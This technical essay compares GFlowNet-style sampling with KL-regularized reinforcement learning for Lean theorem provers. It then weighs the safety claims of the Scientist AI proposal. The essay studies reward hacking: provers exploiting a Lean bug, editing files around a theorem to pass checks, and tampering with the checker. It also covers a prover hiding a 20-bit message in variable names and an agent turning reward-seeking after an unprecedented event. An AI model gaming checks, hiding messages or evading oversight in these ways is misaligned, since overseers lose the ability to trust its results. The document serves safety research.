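The only optimum is to write each script with probability R(y)/Z, which is the GFlowNet's target. Now let R be the tilted weight, base(y) · exp(v(y)/β). The left side becomes E_π[v(y)]/β − KL(π ‖ base), which is J(π)/β. The sampler and the KL-regularized prover therefore have the same objective, up to a constant factor. A GFlowNet that multiplies the weight of failures by e^−15 corresponds to β = 1/15. (The reward in *Proof Flow* has no base-model factor, so it corresponds to an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty.)

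The two also agree at every step of a proof. Let V(s) be the highest expected log-reward plus entropy that a policy can get from the partial proof s onwards. For text built from left to right, the best policy satisfies

V(s) = log Σ exp V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Writing F(s) for exp V(s) turns this into F(s) = Σ F(s′), the condition that flow is conserved. In the example, V is ln 0.10 at the root and ln 0.02 after the tactic that B and C share. The best policy picks that tactic with probability 0.02/0.10, or 20%, just as the GFlowNet does. The subtrajectory balance condition also has a counterpart, which reinforcement learning researchers call path consistency.

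Bengio's group established the equivalence for trees in 2021, but thought it failed for graphs where several routes lead to the same object. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues extended it to those graphs in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023). With an entropy bonus alone, a proof with 24 possible tactic orders would get 24 times its intended weight. They correct this by adding a reward of log P_B at each step, where P_B is the backward policy. If all 24 orders are equally likely under P_B, these rewards sum to −ln 24 along each route and cancel the excess.

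Tiapkin and colleagues also tested the equivalence by training samplers with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN. On artificial grids, Munchausen DQN converged faster than three GFlowNet losses when all used the same fixed backward policy. On a molecule task, it found more of the high-reward regions. They point out that the earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning sampled poorly had used too small an entropy coefficient and omitted the rewards at intermediate steps.

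This doesn't make a GFlowNet a reward maximizer in the ordinary sense. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) mentions two more papers, by Deleu and colleagues and by Mohammadpour and colleagues, that connect GFlowNets to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It objects that all this work concerns an entropy-regularized objective, which differs from the goal of standard reinforcement learning.

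### The same average gradient

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves that trajectory balance and reverse KL, which have the same optimum, also learn in the same way when the policy trains on its own samples. For text, the proof takes three steps.

1. Trajectory balance squares the residual δ(y) = log Z + log π(y) − log R(y). The gradient of δ² with respect to the policy's parameters is 2δ(y) · ∇log π(y), so the average update follows 2 · E_π[δ(y) · ∇log π(y)].
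2. The gradient of the reverse KL divergence is E_π[(log π(y) − log R(y)) · ∇log π(y)], plus a constant times E_π[∇log π(y)].
3. The average E_π[∇log π(y)] equals Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Constants such as log Z therefore have no effect on the average, and the first gradient is exactly twice the second.

In reinforcement learning terms, log Z is a baseline, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. Whitammer and colleagues show that learning log Z by gradient descent amounts to keeping a running average of past rewards. For the tilted target, the reward that trajectory balance effectively gives a script is

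v(y)/β − log(π(y)/base(y)).

At the start of training, the policy is the base model, so the second term is zero and every accepted proof gets the same reward. The first average update towards this target therefore goes in the same direction as plain reward maximization. Training favors neglected proofs only after the proofs' relative probabilities have changed.

Even then it can be slow to take effect. The table uses β = 1/15 and the drifted policy from the previous section.

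| Script | Policy | Target | Plain reward | Trajectory balance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.889 | 0.80 | 1 | 12.6 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.15 | 1 | 15.4 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 16.6 |
| Rejected | 0.100 | almost 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Trajectory balance correctly gives C the highest reward, but the policy writes C only once in a thousand attempts, and A's reward is still above the average of 11.6. Suppose, as in the earlier GRPO example, that each script has its own logit and the failures are spread over 900 scripts. The next average update then makes A more likely and B and C less likely, even though A is already above its target. Training reduces failures before it restores the proportions. Once failures are rare enough, A's reward drops below the average and the update starts to favour B and C, but a short training run could stop before this happens.

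### What changes with replay

The gradient identity holds only on-policy. When samples come from another distribution, an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient must weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under that distribution. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that this weighting makes the estimate very noisy, while trajectory balance does not need it.

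Suppose a policy has nearly forgotten a proof, B, and writes it once in a million attempts, while one in five attempts in the replay buffer is B. The correction multiplies B's contribution by 0.000005, so B has almost no effect. Trajectory balance gives B full weight, so it does differ from KL-regularized reinforcement learning as researchers usually implement it.

Whitammer and colleagues measured the effect in a sampler that draws causal graphs in proportion to their posterior probability, given 100 observations. The graphs had at most five nodes, so they could compute the posterior exactly. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the posterior, which is zero for a perfect match.

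| Method | Four nodes | Five nodes |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy trajectory balance | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| On-policy reverse KL | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Off-policy reverse KL, with correction | 0.605 | 0.656 |
| Off-policy trajectory balance | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |

The two on-policy methods performed almost identically, as the identity implies. Off-policy trajectory balance came hundreds of times closer to the target than either, so the choice of training data mattered far more than whether the method was a GFlowNet.

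It is unclear whether a prover would gain as much, because random exploration works much better on small graphs than on Lean tactics. The advantage isn't exclusive to GFlowNets, since the DQN algorithm that Tiapkin and colleagues used also learns from a replay buffer.

### Lowering the temperature

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a small entropy or KL coefficient, or none. A GFlowNet's entropy coefficient is fixed at 1, so its target doesn't drift towards maximization as training continues, though a designer can deliberately move it that way. Tiapkin and colleagues show that changing the coefficient to λ is equivalent to replacing R with R^(1/λ), provided that any intermediate rewards are rescaled to match. GFlowNet researchers do something similar in practice, and the molecule experiments in both papers raised the reward to powers as high as about 16 to favour the best molecules.

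For a prover, the result depends on whether the designer raises only the verifier's factor or the whole weight to a power. Lowering β affects only the verifier's factor, exp(v(y)/β), so A's share rises no further than 80%, its share under the filtered target. Raising the whole weight to a power also sharpens the base model's preferences. A's share of the accepted probability is then 96% at a power of 2, 99.9% at a power of 4, and all but about one part in 19 million at a power of 10. As the power grows, the policy approaches one that always writes the most likely accepted proof, which is one of the many policies that maximize reward.

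Since a single β is strict on easy theorems and lenient on hard ones, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing the acceptance rate μ that the target should have, and then setting

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − Z)/Z),

where Z is the base model's acceptance rate. For a target that is valid 90% of the time, β would be 0.23 for a theorem that the base model proves one time in ten, and 0.09 for one that it proves once in ten thousand attempts. The same formula would set the failure weight for a GFlowNet.

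Researchers disagree about whether a small β causes collapse by itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target distribution causes it, because small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If a length penalty reduces one accepted proof's reward from 1 to 0.99, then at β = 0.001 the target favours the other proof by an additional factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A GFlowNet that used these rewards directly as weights would favour the other proof by about 1%, but one that used exp(reward/0.001) would favour it by the same factor of e^10.

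If two answers have equal rewards, the target gives them the same probability ratio as the base model at every β, which GX-Chen and colleagues also count as a failure. They raise the reward of good but unlikely answers until all good answers have the same probability under the target. With β = 0.25, B would need an extra reward of 0.42 and C an extra 0.69. This improved diversity without reducing quality in their experiments on language models and a chemical model. But for unrestricted Lean scripts, the same change would bring back the uniform target, which padded scripts can dominate.

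*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that KL regularization prevents collapse because the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak because a probability of one in a trillion is nonzero but useless to a prover. Neither argument explains why GRPO-trained provers stopped proving theorems the base model could prove. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty, the target keeps A 16 times as likely as C, as in the base model. The extra narrowing must come from dropping the penalty, incomplete training, or a network that cannot match the target.

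### When the network can't match the target

To match the filtered target, a prover would have to predict without error which scripts Lean will accept before writing them. Real provers can't do this, and the direction of the KL divergence determines how they handle the uncertainty.

Suppose a base model uses a reliable approach in two thirds of its attempts and a riskier one in the other third. The reliable approach always works. Half the variants of the riskier approach fail, and the network can't tell which half, so it has to make both equally likely. The filtered target uses the riskier approach 20% of the time. Training can change only how often the network chooses each approach, with these results at the optimum:

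| Training | Share of attempts using the riskier approach |
|---|---|
| Forward KL to the filtered target | 20% |
| KL-regularized reinforcement learning, β = 1/15 | 0.03% |
| On-policy trajectory balance, failures weighted by e^−15 | 0.03% |
| Trajectory balance with replay, half of the replayed risky attempts failed | 0.03% |
| Trajectory balance with replay, a tenth of them failed | 10% |

On-policy GFlowNet training, like reinforcement learning, makes the network almost stop using the riskier approach. Reverse KL penalizes failed attempts so heavily that even a small chance of failure outweighs the benefit of matching the proportions. With forward KL, the network keeps using the approach despite a 10% failure rate.

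The two replay rows also show that the minimum of trajectory balance is independent of where the samples come from only when the network can match the target exactly. Otherwise, the approximation it learns depends on the training data, and a buffer that contains many failures doesn't protect against collapse.

The toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows the same mechanism without assuming an inability to judge proofs. In one example, the policy generated sequences of three symbols, and nine of the 27 possible sequences were valid. After KL-regularized training, the policy put 97% of its probability on a single valid sequence at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.05. On-policy trajectory balance with a failure weight of e^−15 follows the same average gradient as training at β = 1/15, so its result should fall between these two.

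Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty then measures forward KL from the base model, not from the filtered target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the total probability of all strategies other than the best one is at most β(1 − ν)/Δ, where ν is the best strategy's share under the base model and Δ is its lead in reward. In the example above, β is 1/15, ν is 2/3 and Δ is 1/2, so the riskier approach gets at most 4.4%, which is far more than 0.03% but much less than the 20% in the target.

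A stronger ordinary KL penalty reduces the pressure but also lowers accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports this trade-off in path-planning tasks, where diversity kept falling during training without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and it could hold back learning when the base model was weak. Kruszewski and colleagues' high-penalty GRPO run had similar results in Lean.

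### How GFlowNet researchers defend the difference

Whitammer and colleagues, who include Bengio, proved the gradient identity themselves. Their argument for GFlowNets is compatible with it, because they credit off-policy training with helping a sampler find many separate good regions. The causal-graph results support this argument.

They also claim that trajectory balance can do better than either KL divergence in on-policy training. On a 128-by-128 grid with four high-reward regions, trajectory balance found all four and modelled them precisely. Forward KL found them faster but modelled them badly, while reverse KL could reach a low loss without finding them all. But the methods also learned a backward policy in this experiment, so the identity doesn't hold there. A prover that writes text from left to right has no backward policy to learn, so this claim doesn't apply to it.

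Another defence of GFlowNets is that the framework makes designers choose a target explicitly. Korbak and colleagues value separating the choice of a target distribution from the work of approximating it, because this distinguishes a bad target from a bad fit. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that an explicit target makes the developer's choice easier to scrutinize. These are good reasons to think in terms of distributions, but they apply equally to KL-regularized reinforcement learning once its target is written down.

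For provers, then, the strongest defence depends on data. Replay can bring back proofs that the policy has almost stopped generating, but only if someone has already found them.

### Testing whether a prover samples from its target

A few measurements that take little compute can show whether a prover matches its target distribution, which pass@k can't. They require theorems with several known proofs, preferably ones that the prover didn't see in training.

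The first is a linear regression of log π(y) on log base(y) over the known proofs of a theorem. If the policy matches the filtered target, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −log Z, which is 2.30 in the example. A slope of 0 indicates a uniform distribution, and a slope of 2 means that the policy's probabilities are proportional to the squared target weights. The drifted policy in the table above has a slope of about 2.5.

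Whitammer and colleagues used a related test for molecules, the correlation between log-probability and log-reward. A policy that squares the weights also has a perfect correlation, so the slope has to be checked too. The untrained base model has a slope of exactly 1, so the intercept also matters. Its intercept of 0 shows that it hasn't shifted any probability from failures to proofs. Each theorem needs its own line, because Z varies between theorems and long proofs have low probabilities under both models. The rank bias that He and colleagues found in GRPO corresponds to a slope above 1.

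The second measurement uses trajectory balance residuals. On theorems that the base model proves fairly often, rejection sampling provides exact samples from the filtered target. The average residual on the policy's samples minus the average on the exact samples equals the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. The unknown log Z cancels out, as it does in the bound that Hu, Chen and colleagues derive. For the drifted policy, with failures weighted by e^−15, the two averages are 1.11 and −0.52, so the two divergences sum to 1.63. Failures account for nearly all of the first average, and the second is negative because of neglected proofs.

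The third is to track rare known proofs at every checkpoint. If the target probability of C is 5%, a good sampler should write it about 50 times in 1,000 attempts, while the drifted policy would write it about once. Computing log π(C) directly takes less compute and gives the exact log-probability of that script. Sampling is still useful because the policy may have kept C's argument but changed its wording. Researchers could detect this by comparing the lemmas the scripts use or the proof terms Lean produces from them.

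These measurements would be most informative for comparing three provers trained on the same theorems: one with KL-regularized reinforcement learning, one with on-policy trajectory balance at the same β, and one with trajectory balance and replay. The gradient identity implies that the first two should perform alike, apart from noise and optimizer differences. If the third covers more proofs, the improvement comes from replay. The public Lean experiments do not settle this comparison.

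## Whether a sampling prover is safer than a reward-maximizing one

Writing many different proofs doesn't necessarily make a prover safer than one that always writes the same proof. The case for the safety of sampling rests instead on the claims that a sampler is less likely than a maximizer to exploit mistakes in its reward, and that a model trained without any reward for changing the world is unlikely to develop goals of its own. Experiments in Lean can test the first claim but are a poor test of the second.

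### Provers that exploited their checkers

At least three of the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are invalid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces them to a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The tactic `apply?` could leave a hidden `sorry` in the proof, and a second error then suppressed the usual warning. Lean therefore reported success even though the theorem had never passed its kernel's ordinary check.

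Three proofs don't show that reinforcement learning caused the exploit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, provide better evidence, because they saw cheating spread during training. Their reward required that the file compile and that the target theorem be unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions. Around step 80, the pass rate on training problems suddenly surged. The researchers found that the model was cheating, added a program that inspects the structure of each file, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

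| Checks passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| No cheating found either | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the original reward, 71% of the outputs that passed the first two checks failed the third, compared with 29% under the repaired reward. The training had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

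A prover can also earn its reward with a valid proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a careless translation into Lean can change what a theorem means. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory assumptions, so any conclusion could be proved from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they had machine-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The counts include duplicates, because many variants share problems.

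Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, checking which axioms each proof relies on, and applying the strictest available checks to the reward itself. These measures help however the prover is trained, and the choice between sampling and maximization matters only for the mistakes that remain.

### When an exploit is rare, and when it is the only way to pass

Suppose the base model writes a genuine proof of a theorem with probability 0.099 and a script that exploits a bug with probability 0.001. Lean accepts both and rejects everything else. The acceptance rate Z is 0.10, so the filtered target gives the exploit a probability of 0.001/0.10, or 1%. Reward maximization does not favor this split over 100% exploits, because both earn the same reward.

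In practice, training a maximizer may favor the exploit over honest proofs. An honest proof usually works for only one theorem, but the same exploit may work for thousands, so training reinforces the exploit far more often. The exploit also works every time, while honest attempts often fail.

The second advantage affects samplers too, because the 1% figure assumes a perfect match with the target. Suppose the network can't fully predict which honest attempts will succeed, so some of them keep failing. The table gives the share of attempts that use the exploit at the optimum, with failures weighted by e^−15 in the reverse-KL column:

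| Honest attempts that succeed | Plain reward maximization | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 1% |
| 90% | 100% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 100% | Any share | 1% | 1% |

The reverse-KL column applies both to KL-regularized reinforcement learning and to a GFlowNet trained on its own samples, because the two have the same optimum. A sampler trained either way can therefore exploit a bug almost as often as a maximizer if it is inaccurate. The provers that Kruszewski and colleagues trained failed on roughly 30% to 40% of attempts, so the middle rows are the realistic ones. Forward KL again keeps the target's proportions despite the failures.

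Now suppose that no honest proof passes and that the base model writes the exploit once in a million attempts. The filtered target then assigns the exploit a probability of 100%, because conditioning on success removes every honest proof.

A softer target helps somewhat. If failures have a weight of e^−15, the exploit gets 77% of the probability, but at e^−10 it gets only 2.2%. A genuine proof with a base probability of one in a million would get the same share, so softening the target also makes the prover less likely to sample proofs of the hardest theorems.

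This second case arises whenever a training set contains a false statement and the checker has a bug, because only an exploit can pass as a proof of that statement. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the exploit, a prover that samples 32 attempts at a time would find it in about one batch in 31,000. A prover that has already learned the exploit on other theorems may find it much sooner.

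A learned reward adds another source of error. *Proof Flow* used a second model to give partial credit for unfinished proofs, and a prover can exploit such a model's mistakes whether it is trained to sample proofs or to maximize reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that language models trained on human feedback learned to exploit weaknesses in their reward models.

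How much sampling helps depends on how the target distribution uses the reward. Suppose useful partial proofs have a total base probability of 0.099 and a score of 0.5, while worthless ones have a total base probability of 0.001 and are mistakenly scored 1. A maximizer writes only worthless proofs. A sampler that draws proofs in proportion to base probability times score writes worthless ones 2% of the time, but this rises to 99.6% if the score is replaced by exp(score/0.05).

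Nobody appears to have tested these calculations experimentally in Lean. Researchers could plant a harmless bug with a known base probability in the checker, train provers with different losses, and count how often each prover exploits the bug. Neither Ho et al. nor Kruszewski et al. compared how often their provers cheated.

### The small cost of leaving an imitator behind

Moving all of a prover's attempts to an exploit with base probability p produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the base distribution, which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million exploit. When failures are weighted by e^−15, a success has a log weight 15 higher than a failure. The exploit gets most of the probability in the second case because 15 is greater than 13.8.

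*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a similar weakness affects much more capable agents. It analyses an agent that maximizes an imperfect reward but must stay close, in KL divergence, to a model that imitates trusted humans. The imitator does ideal Bayesian inference over every program that could explain the humans' behaviour, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length.

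The argument runs as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the humans well. Another program behaves identically until some unprecedented event happens, and then pursues reward.
2. The event has never happened, so the two programs have made the same predictions, and no past data can tell them apart.
3. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The imitator therefore still gives reward-seeking behaviour after the event a probability of roughly one in a million.
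4. The agent can wait for the event and then switch to that behaviour. This costs at most about 20 bits of KL divergence, or 14 in natural units, for the whole of the agent's remaining life.

The theorem's bound is the length of the programs needed to describe the reward, the event and one number, plus a constant. The bound doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer events unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

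Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and got more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation. With the cap at 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long silent conversation scored well. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the base model also predicted more silence.

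When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the budget-20 agent 89% of the time and to the budget-10 agent 85% of the time. The experiment shows that a small total KL divergence can permanently change how a model behaves, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. In the theory, the behavior is simple because it is optimal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for some other reason, and that the model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly.

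They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans assigns to it. It asks for human help with the remaining probability. If three such models assign an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent close to this imitator is also close to the real humans. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation, so the proposal remains untested.

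This result matters for sampling because a sampler whose target is the base model's probability times exp(reward/β) has the same optimum as an agent with a KL penalty. If the reward depends on events in the world, sampling doesn't remove the danger. Scientist AI's Predictor, the component that estimates whether statements are true, avoids the problem because its target includes no reward for outcomes. The case for its safety therefore depends more on which distribution it is trained to match than on the fact that it matches one.

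### A reward maximizer can pass the consequence-invariance test

Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training never favour a model for the real-world effects of deploying its answers. A reward-maximizing Lean prover arguably meets this requirement, because its reward depends on the theorem, the script and the version of Lean, not on what anyone later does with the proof.

The formal test, which reshuffles future events, gives the same answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that the test does not assess anything the past already determines. Reshuffling cannot change whether a script proves a theorem, because that is a mathematical fact. The definition is for models that assign probabilities to statements, so applying it to a prover takes some interpretation, but it does not distinguish reward maximization from sampling.

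This makes theorem proving a weak test of the safety claim. If a GFlowNet-trained prover were harmless, that wouldn't show that consequence-invariance was the reason, since a GRPO-trained prover meets the same requirement. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes agency as a combination of affordances (means of acting), goal-directedness and intelligence. A prover that only outputs scripts has few affordances, whatever its training objective.

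A defender of Scientist AI could reply that Bengio and colleagues (2026) require both consequence-invariance and an objective with a single optimum, the Bayesian posterior. Reward maximization has many optima, and a prover can use the choice among them for something other than proving theorems. For example, suppose a proof has 20 variable names, and the base model picks each from two options with equal probability. A prover could use these choices to encode a 20-bit message. Reward maximization doesn't penalize this, while a prover that always wrote the same message would have a reverse KL divergence of 20 · ln 2, or about 14, from the filtered target. Having a single target is a real advantage, but KL-regularized reinforcement learning has it too. A sampler would also preserve any such pattern already present in the base model.

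The defender could add that the reward doesn't always depend on the script alone. Lean files can run code while Lean checks them, so without a sandbox a script might tamper with the checker. The reward would then depend on what the prover did to its computer. Provers that edit files and call tools have more opportunities to do this than those that write a single script.

A commenter on the online summary by Bengio and colleagues (2025) ranks kinds of training by how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. The commenter considers the risk higher if the reward depends on outcomes in the world, measured over long periods, with fast feedback. Training a system on a company's share price over several years would rank near the top, current reinforcement learning for language models well below it, and training on the outputs themselves, regardless of their effects, at the bottom. Whole-proof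 training in a sandbox belongs near the bottom, whether it uses GRPO or trajectory balance.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues (2026) also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They assume that a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. They define this increase using the exact posterior.

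The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network is randomly initialized, and let C be the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small C, because it means training has no direct signal that would select dangerous Predictors. The inequality itself does not assume consequence-invariance.

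R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. A Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times to let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

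Bengio and colleagues (2026) present this number as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption. If one random network in a million had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R could be around 10^−6 instead of 10^−20,000. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Rarity alone doesn't show that training will avoid dangerous networks, because networks that can prove theorems are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. The risk depends on whether anything in training favors the dangerous ones, even by accident.

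One worry is that the network could contain an inner optimizer, a process that pursues a goal that the training objective doesn't reward. According to the paper, the bound covers dangerous mistakes whatever their cause. To do harm, an inner optimizer would have to either show up in the system's explanations for its answers or produce a coordinated pattern of errors. Such patterns should be rare, and the objective penalizes errors. This argument is weakest for errors too infrequent to affect the average loss much, so the paper requires that safety-related questions get a minimum share of the training weight.

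A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The design makes the Predictor express its reasoning as statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network could hold information that never appears in those statements. They argue that the bound doesn't depend on a full solution.

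The safety case also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, and that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't establish the claim.

The paper doesn't test the Predictor's accuracy. It argues that a well-trained Predictor would retain the predictive power of an ordinary language model, but says it hasn't verified that current training methods achieve this. Its accuracy guarantees apply only in the limit of enough data and computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this can't be confirmed until someone trains a competitive Predictor. It also describes the paper as a formal case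 that rests on assumptions rather than a guarantee.

None of this applies directly to the Lean provers in the published experiments. They start from pretrained language models, in which unwanted behavior may be common, and they produce proof scripts instead of probabilities that a guardrail could check.

### Predictions can be turned into actions

Several critics doubt that an honest predictor would remain harmless in use. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that if someone asked such a system how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do it. Another commenter on the 2025 summary gives the example of a program that rates chess moves. Once someone uses it to play by choosing its top-rated move, it becomes a chess player without any change to the program.

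Bengio largely accepts the point about use. In an April 2026 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that one can turn the Predictor into an agent by asking how likely each action is to achieve a goal without violating a safety condition. He regards this as the next research step and expects similar guarantees to hold. The July 2026 paper does not cover agents built on the Predictor.

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted success reintroduces maximization. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true success probability of 0.50, and the Predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.66, so an agent that picks the top-rated plan systematically picks one whose success the Predictor overestimates. If the Predictor also underestimates the harm from some plans, this selection can favour those plans. Sampling plans in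 proportion to their estimated success would reduce this effect, but if only harmful plans can achieve the goal, conditioning on success selects a harmful one, as in the second exploit case.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system can't learn what causes what from passive data without causal assumptions or experiments, and that reinforcement learning provides the experiments. A commenter replies that some helpful assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally precede effects. Scientist AI could also get experimental results from outside code or human researchers. A Lean prover can't help settle this dispute, because checking a proof doesn't require intervening in the world.

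### What Lean can't check

Lean either accepts or rejects each script, whereas most evidence about the world leaves a claim uncertain. If a Predictor gives a drug a 70% chance of working and the drug fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable. To judge the Predictor, researchers have to compare many of its forecasts with what happened, and even a perfect record on past drugs doesn't guarantee good forecasts for a new kind of drug.

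Some important claims can never be checked against an outcome. Bengio and colleagues (2026) class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so a Predictor can only infer their probability from other evidence. A guardrail may need to judge such claims, for example whether another AI system wrote a message to deceive someone. To learn about them, the Predictor relies on a data format that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training on Lean proofs wouldn't test this distinction, because every accepted proof is already a verified fact.

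Releasing a prediction can also change what happens. Suppose customers would rush to withdraw their money if a trusted system put the probability of their bank collapsing above one half, so the bank would have a 90% chance of collapsing after such a forecast and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate once released, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish. In the Scientist AI design, outside code makes this choice using explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The problem doesn't arise for theorems, since a prover's output doesn't affect whether a theorem is true.
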